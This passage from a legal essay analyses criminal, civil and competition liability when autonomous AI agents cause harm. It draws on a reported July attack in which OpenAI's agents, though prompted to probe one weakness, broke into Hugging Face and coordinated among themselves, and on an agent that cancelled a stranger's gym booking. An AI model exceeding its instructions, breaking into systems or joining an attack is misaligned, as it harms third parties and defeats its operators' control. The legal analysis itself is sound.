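This would also be the main obstacle to a prosecution over the July attack. OpenAI's prompt limited the agents to the specified weakness, which is evidence that nobody wanted them to break into Hugging Face. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would need to show that an identifiable person realised there was a risk of unauthorised access and unreasonably took it. The staff who responded to the June alert knew that agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, but that is far from proof that they foresaw an attack on another company.

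In the unforeseen version, the tenant has committed no offence that requires intention or recklessness, though the company might sue her for negligence.

### Would it help to make agents legal persons?

The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality but does not propose it. One reason to consider it is the risk of harm for which nobody is liable. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* presents this risk as a central concern of the Commission's paper. The unforeseen crash is not clearly an example of the problem, because criminal law often leaves accidents unpunished, and it is not obvious that the tenant should be guilty of anything merely because an agent was involved.

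Legal personality could also make it harder to convict people who intend harm. If an agent could be guilty of a crime, its own decision might break the causal link between the tenant and the crash, as the heroin buyer's did. The tenant would then no longer be the perpetrator, and prosecutors would have to prove that she had helped, encouraged or conspired with her agent. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* also reports the commission's point that there would have to be some way to punish an AI system.

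English courts will probably have to make do with the existing doctrines for some time. The new projects in the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) include product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, but not criminal liability for AI.

### Encouraging a crime that may never happen

Suppose the tenant tells her agent to organise the crash, but the forum deletes the agent's post before anybody reads it. Nobody has been harmed, but she may still have committed a crime.

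Section 44 of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it, even if the crime never takes place. A person does not have this intention merely because the encouragement was a foreseeable result of what they did. Section 45 covers people who believe that a crime *will* happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Neither section covers the tenant who thinks that a crash might happen. Acting reasonably is a defence under both sections.

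The tenant who wants the crash is a better fit, but only a person can commit a crime, so instructing an AI agent may not count as encouraging crime. The Act partly deals with this by letting prosecutors rely on the encourager's own guilty state of mind when the person encouraged would have been innocent. The Act would be easier to apply if human operators could also read the post.

American law has a similar difficulty. Under the Model Penal Code, *solicitation* means asking or encouraging "another person" to commit a crime. The general federal solicitation statute covers only violent felonies, so it would not apply to an attack on a booking system. A charge of *attempt* may work better in both countries. Somebody who has told an autonomous agent to carry out an attack may have nothing left to do, so it is hard to argue that the attack was still at the planning stage.

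The night manager may deserve blame without being guilty of a crime. He expected a crash, but all he did was leave the post up, and doing nothing doesn't usually count as helping with a crime. English courts have made exceptions for people who had a right to control the perpetrator, such as a car owner who sits beside a dangerous driver and doesn't intervene. A prosecutor could argue that the night manager's control over the forum was similar.

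Even then, the night manager wanted more visitors, and expecting a crash would be only evidence that he intended to help cause it. There must also be a crime for him to have helped with. There was one if the tenant wanted the crash, but not if she asked only for a repair and the other operators were innocent. His guilt may therefore depend on the state of mind of the tenant, whom he has never met.

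### What a message on a shared platform proves

Competition law defines joint action more loosely than criminal law does. Under EU law, companies can break the rules through a *concerted practice*, in which they knowingly coordinate their behaviour without necessarily reaching an agreement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces a 2016 judgment by the EU Court of Justice on how to prove this when the companies communicate only through a shared platform.

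Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. On 27 August 2009, shortly after noon, its administrator sent a message through the system's internal mail announcing that discounts above 3% would automatically fall to 3% from 2 p.m. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law, reasoning that an agency that did not object could assume the others would apply the cap too. Several agencies said they had never read the message.

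The court separated two questions that the authority had run together:

1. **Did the agency know about the message?** Sending it does not prove this. With other consistent evidence, a court may presume that the agency knew, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it did not receive the message, did not look at it or looked only later.
2. **Did an agency that knew take part?** A court may presume that it did, unless the agency publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap. A concerted practice also requires that the companies then acted on the market as a result of the coordination.

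The first point applies well to AI agents, because delivery of a message was also poor evidence on the July board that an agent had read it. But even if a log proved what an agent had read, a court would still have to decide whether to treat the agent's operator as knowing it too.

The closest parallel would be three repair companies whose pricing agents use the same message board. One agent posts that nobody should charge less than £90 for a visit, and the other two raise their prices. If a company had told its agent to follow such posts, the case against the company would be strong.

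Another 2016 judgment from the same court, *VM Remonts*, suggests how a company might be liable without having given that order. It concerned an outside contractor who had helped several companies rig their bids for a contract. The court held that a company could be liable if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. The last condition could cover a company that realises its pricing agent may coordinate with others and uses it anyway. A company that runs its own agent may well also meet the control condition, and could then be liable even for coordination it did not foresee.

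The second half of *Eturas* does not apply to the crash, because the operators on the forum were not competitors coordinating their prices, and a criminal court cannot presume that somebody who read a message and stayed silent took part in a crime. The judges in *Jogee* stressed that mere association is not enough for guilt, though it can be evidence of encouragement.

The judgment is still a useful guide to how to withdraw. The court accepted that a travel agency could not object to every other recipient, because it did not know who they were, and that a clear objection to the platform's administrator could be enough. An operator who discovers that their agent has joined an attack through a forum faces the same problem. Immediately stopping the agent and writing to the forum would not undo any harm, but it would be good evidence that the operator had never meant to take part.

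## Civil liability and the burden of proof

The tenant who asked only for a repair has committed no crime, but the repair company has lost a night's bookings, worth say £20,000, and may sue her for the money. In most civil claims it doesn't matter whether she meant harm, and the company only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. But she ran none of the forty agents that flooded the company, so the company needs a rule that makes her pay for what other people's agents did.

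### Answering for an agent's acts

An employer has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*, or *respondeat superior* in American cases. An AI agent cannot be an employee. Gabison and Xian add that it cannot yet be an agent in the legal sense either, because that relationship requires both sides to consent. Courts can still apply the employment rules by analogy, or treat the AI agent as a tool whose acts are its user's own.

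Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia still made the airline pay $812.02.

The employment analogy is more useful when an agent does something its user never asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. Employers are liable for harm caused by a delivery driver who takes a small detour, but not by one who goes off on a "frolic". *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply this distinction to agents that drift from their task. Cancelling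 a rival's booking looks like a bad way of doing the job, so on this view the man would probably be liable to the stranger.

With recruitment, the analogy fails at an earlier step, because the bookkeeper's agent, C, never belonged to the tenant. Srinivasan argues that vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents of different companies choose one another. That overstates the requirement, since employers regularly pay damages for acts they had forbidden. But the company would still have to show that C was working for the tenant.

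Its best argument would be that she had borrowed C. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirer told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held that the board was still his employer and had to pay damages. The bookkeeper likewise set C up and could stop it at any time, while the tenant's agent could only send it requests. The argument would be stronger if C had taken detailed orders, as many agents in July did from JAN183411.

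### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the company has to prove that the tenant owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind she could have foreseen. Gabison and Xian point to negligent hiring, which here would mean choosing an unsuitable agent, and negligent supervision, both of which the law already recognises in employers. A tenant who let her agent post to strangers all night without checking on it might be liable for negligent supervision. She would answer that she could not have foreseen that forty strangers' agents would get involved, let alone that one of them would send 900 requests.

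Even a perfect trace might not lead to compensation, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost trade when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The repair company's lost bookings look like a similar kind of loss.

The repair company could instead sue for interference with its computers. Intel lost such a case against a former employee in 2003 because his mass emails had not impaired its systems, but the flood of requests plainly impaired the repair company's. This claim covers only intentional interference, so it would work much better against the tenant who wanted the crash than against the one who was careless.

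Some lawyers think existing law is adequate. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible claim available against developers of advanced AI. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

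This kind of inference traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever did the damage, though courts have sometimes extended it to groups. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court made everyone who had charge of him while he was unconscious explain what had happened. A court could reasonably make OpenAI explain the July attack, since it ran all the agents and holds the records. The inference fits forty strangers much less well, because they didn't jointly control anything and many polite requests don't show which of them was careless.

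Another view is that liability should not depend on carelessness. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where American law makes people pay for the damage however careful they were. The English counterpart comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) raises the possibility of applying the rule to the July attack. However, English courts have since confined it to things that escape from one person's land and damage another's, which hardly describes an intrusion into servers.

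Such *strict liability* would spare Hugging Face from having to prove that OpenAI was careless. In an online debate, *We should push for no fault liability*, one participant replies that negligence law already gives OpenAI the right incentives by making it pay. That is true only if the victim can prove negligence, which requires records that OpenAI controls. But strict liability would do little for the repair company, because asking for a boiler repair isn't dangerous in the way that blasting is.

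### Product liability

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers products liability one of the most promising approaches. A claimant can sue firms along the supply chain, but has to show that the product was defectively designed or made, or lacked an adequate warning. Such a claim targets whoever made the agents, not the tenant.

Srinivasan sees a difficulty in applying the rules on components to agents. The maker of a sound part is usually not liable for what somebody else builds with it, but the firm that assembles the product is. When one agent picks others as it runs, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never chose. Recruitment makes this harder, because the forty agents brought together on the forum were finished products, and none had been sold as a part.

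But the company may not need an assembled product. C sent one small firm 900 requests in a night because a stranger's post had asked it to. A simple cap on requests would have prevented the crash, and the company could argue against C's developer that the lack of a cap made C's design defective. It would not need to know who wrote the post to make this argument.

A product liability claim would face two obstacles. Product liability, like negligence, rarely covers purely financial loss. A court might also class the agent as a service, in which case, as Gabison and Xian explain, the claimant usually has to prove negligence instead.

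### Joint wrongdoing

People who carry out a wrong together are each liable for all of it. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a British charity was liable for activists who had freed tuna from a fish farm's cages. A person who helps with a wrong is liable if the help is more than trivial and is part of a common plan. The charity was not liable because it had raised only a small sum. The forty operators never had a common plan, and a plan that their agents made among themselves is not theirs unless they adopted it.

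Careless people who have never met can also be liable for the same harm if their acts combine to cause it. This is probably the best way to hold the tenant liable in a recruitment case, but the company would have to prove carelessness and causation against each defendant separately. Srinivasan calls this nearly impossible without a record of what the agents sent each other.

The forum knew more than the operators, since the company had written to the forum's night manager. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a platform does not aid a terrorist attack merely by hosting the attackers' group and recommending its posts. The claimants needed to show conscious, culpable participation. A manager who ignores a specific warning because the post is drawing visitors comes closer to that. But a US statute, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what others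 post, so an American forum might well pay nothing.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. When the bill was before the state senate, the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument.

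Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows all three. The tenant could not defend herself by saying that her agent had acted on its own, but she could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood, or that the bookkeeper was more to blame.

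Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which of them loses the defence. The wording seems to cover all three, as long as each developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. It does not specify how to divide the damages among them. Courts would also have to decide whether the tenant "used" C by recruiting it.

### The lawsuits over the July attack

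The first of two lawsuits in California relies on AB 316. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, alleging that a break-in by the company's agents violated the state's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

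AB 316 may not help LASST much, because the computer crime law covers only *knowing* access. AB 316 removes an excuse but doesn't prove what anybody at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness seems more likely to succeed, because OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were scanning the company's own network but apparently learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it.

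LASST also had to explain why it could sue, because only the owner or lessee of the system can claim damages under the computer crime law. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show a loss of its own. LASST says its loss is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. LASST wants an injunction and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

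On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit. He alleges that OpenAI endangered and misled the public and that its conduct is a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that he appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

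Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued, as far as public reports show, but its chief executive asked OpenAI for every record of what the agents had executed and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in July.

Nobody has to find the originating instruction in these suits, because OpenAI wrote the prompt and ran every agent. It would be the defendant whether the attack began with PHASEONE10841 or another agent.

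### Europe's new rules, and the ones it dropped

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but can get help in three ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
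- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, it is enough to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence.

These rules could help with tracing, since a developer that refuses to produce its logs would start at a disadvantage. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they did not use solely for work. Neither the repair company nor Hugging Face would qualify.

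If a customer were hurt in a gas explosion because she could not get through to the company that night, she might be able to sue C's developer under the directive. The developer could not reduce what it owed her by arguing that other people's agents had contributed to the harm. In judging C's design, the court would also have to consider how C could be expected to interact with other products. The directive would not apply to the tenant, because she did not make a product.

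A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims against people who use AI carelessly. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. This might have linked the tenant's carelessness to her own agent's post. The company would still have had to prove that the post led to C's requests, and recruitment makes that link hard to prove.

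### What "more likely than not" means for a rerun

Many American courts interpret "more likely than not" as a doubling of risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court considered claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, and required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. If the cause never prevents the harm, the probability that it was necessary is $1 - r_0/r_1$, where $r_1$ is the rate of harm with the cause and $r_0$ is the rate without it. This probability is above one half exactly when $r_1$ is more than twice $r_0$.

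In the earlier made-up reruns, the collective action occurred in 18 of 20 runs with the instruction and 6 of 20 without it. The instruction tripled the rate, so it passes the test of more than doubling it. The defendant's expert would object that 40 runs are too few, but a civil court does not need to be 95% sure that the ratio is above two. It could accept 67% as the best available estimate of the probability that the instruction caused the action.

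Courts sometimes assume that failing the doubling test proves more than it does. The next table gives the range of possible probabilities that the instruction was necessary, without the earlier assumption that an instruction never prevents an action.

| Rate with the instruction | Rate without it | Ratio | Probability that it was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 67–78% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33–44% |
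| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 20–100% |

The second instruction was probably not necessary. The third has an even lower ratio, but it could have been necessary every time the action occurred, because it might cause the action in some runs and prevent it in others. Dismissing the third claim on the ratio alone would therefore be a mistake, and a court should look at the transcripts.

Many lawyers and philosophers object to deciding a case on a statistic. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off its course at night. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that street, but Massachusetts' highest court held that this was not enough to show whose bus it was.

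Suppose a forum's records show that 501 of 1,000 agents joined an attack, but not which ones. Any given agent is slightly more likely than not to have taken part. If that were enough to establish liability, the victim could win against all 1,000 operators, including the 499 whose agents did nothing. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the same point with a rodeo where 501 of 1,000 spectators had not paid.

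A rerun is better evidence than these figures because it starts from the records of the actual event and tests how the harm came about. It is more like testing the brakes of the car that crashed than quoting a general failure rate for brakes. But reruns give only an average, so a single transcript line showing, for example, that C decided to contact the company before it had seen the post could outweigh all of them.

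A long trace has another weakness. Suppose that each of four findings is 80% likely: the account was the tenant's, her agent wrote the post, the post moved C, and the system would otherwise have survived. If the findings are independent, the chance that all four are true is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

Each finding is more likely than not to be true, which meets the civil standard of proof, but the probability that all of them are true falls below that standard. Courts usually judge each element of a claim separately, though scholars disagree about whether they should. An investigator should report both the individual probabilities and the joint probability, and let the court decide which to use.

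### When nobody can say which agent did it

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for claimants who could not show which of several wrongdoers had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

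This rule would suit the case in which three posts asked C for the same thing and any of them could have prompted it to act. If all three operators were careless, it could be fair to make each one disprove its part. The rule suits the case of the forty operators less well, because most of them may have done nothing careless. It is already somewhat unfair between two hunters, and it would be much more unfair if 39 operators had to pay for what one did.

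In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took a hormone drug during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and the claimants could not identify which company had made the drug their mothers took. California's Supreme Court therefore let them recover from each company in proportion to its share of the market. This was roughly fair because the companies had all used the same formula.

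AI agents have no common formula, so a court would have to adjust the shares. Suppose the logs are gone, and two developers each supplied half the agents on the forum. Tests show that the first developer's agents answer a call like the tenant's 10% of the time, and the second's 30%. The first developer's share would then be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 25\%.$$

This makes sense if the main problem was the models' readiness to join, but much less sense if somebody deliberately triggered their actions, because that person would pay nothing.

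Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of the people liable for an indivisible harm. That person then has to recover the others' shares from them. Gabison and Xian expect courts to find this tempting for groups of agents, since it avoids a dispute between experts over who contributed what. California limited the rule in 1986, but it still applies there to economic losses such as missed bookings.

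Suppose a court finds that the tenant was careless and assigns her 5% of the fault. Her fair share of the £20,000 loss is £1,000, but if the bookkeeper is bankrupt and nobody can trace the others, she owes the company the full amount. The rule protects victims well, but when agents cause the harm, it makes the few operators who are traced pay the shares of all those who are not.

A court could instead make each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. On the rerun figures, a careless tenant would owe about £13,300 of the £20,000. In 2006, English judges adopted a similar rule for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and divided damages according to how much each employer had added to the risk. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer had to pay in full even though it had raised the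 victim's risk by only 18%. The judges were following a special rule for mesothelioma, which courts have been reluctant to extend to other cases.

### Comparing the proposed reforms

The SAFE AI Act, the proposal in Congress that bears most directly on liability, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, the repair company might be able to sue the developer of C's model without looking for the tenant. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Neither it nor the two other major bills on advanced AI is law.

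The mandatory handover log that Srinivasan wants is the least controversial of the reforms because it doesn't require assigning blame in advance. But a court would still have to decide who should pay, and the log wouldn't record recruitment through a forum.

She also suggests several rules for dividing liability, including a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. A victim would then know whom to sue first. The presumption works well if one agent hands out all the tasks. In July, though, PHASEONE10841 opened the board, the successor organised the research into the scorer, and JAN183411 directed much of the attack. If three companies had run these agents, a court would have had to decide which agent was the coordinator, the hardest part of the tracing, before it could apply the presumption.

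Gabison and Xian make a related objection, that liability for the coordinating agent alone gives nobody a reason to improve the others. In the boiler case, C's developer was probably the company that could most easily have prevented the crash. A presumption against the first agent's *operator* would be worse in this respect, because it would put the burden on a tenant who can't inspect or change the software.

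A better rule would presume that a developer or business operator is at fault if its agent took part and it cannot produce the agent's log. This would extend the EU's disclosure rule beyond products and give companies a reason to keep records before anyone orders them to. It would also cover recruited agents, if someone can identify who ran them.

Compulsory insurance is the only one of these reforms that could pay a victim when the trace fails. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate the victim first, and lets it then recover the money from whoever was at fault. When nobody can trace a driver, a body funded by all motor insurers pays the victim. A similar fund for agents could have paid the repair company within weeks, while insurers argued about the tenant, the bookkeeper and the developers.

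Insurers would find agents harder to cover than cars. Car accidents are mostly independent, but a flaw in a widely used model could make thousands of policyholders' agents join the same attack at once. Insurers would need a cap on payouts or a government guarantee. They would also have to charge more for agents that answer strangers' posts, because otherwise operators would have little reason to prevent this.
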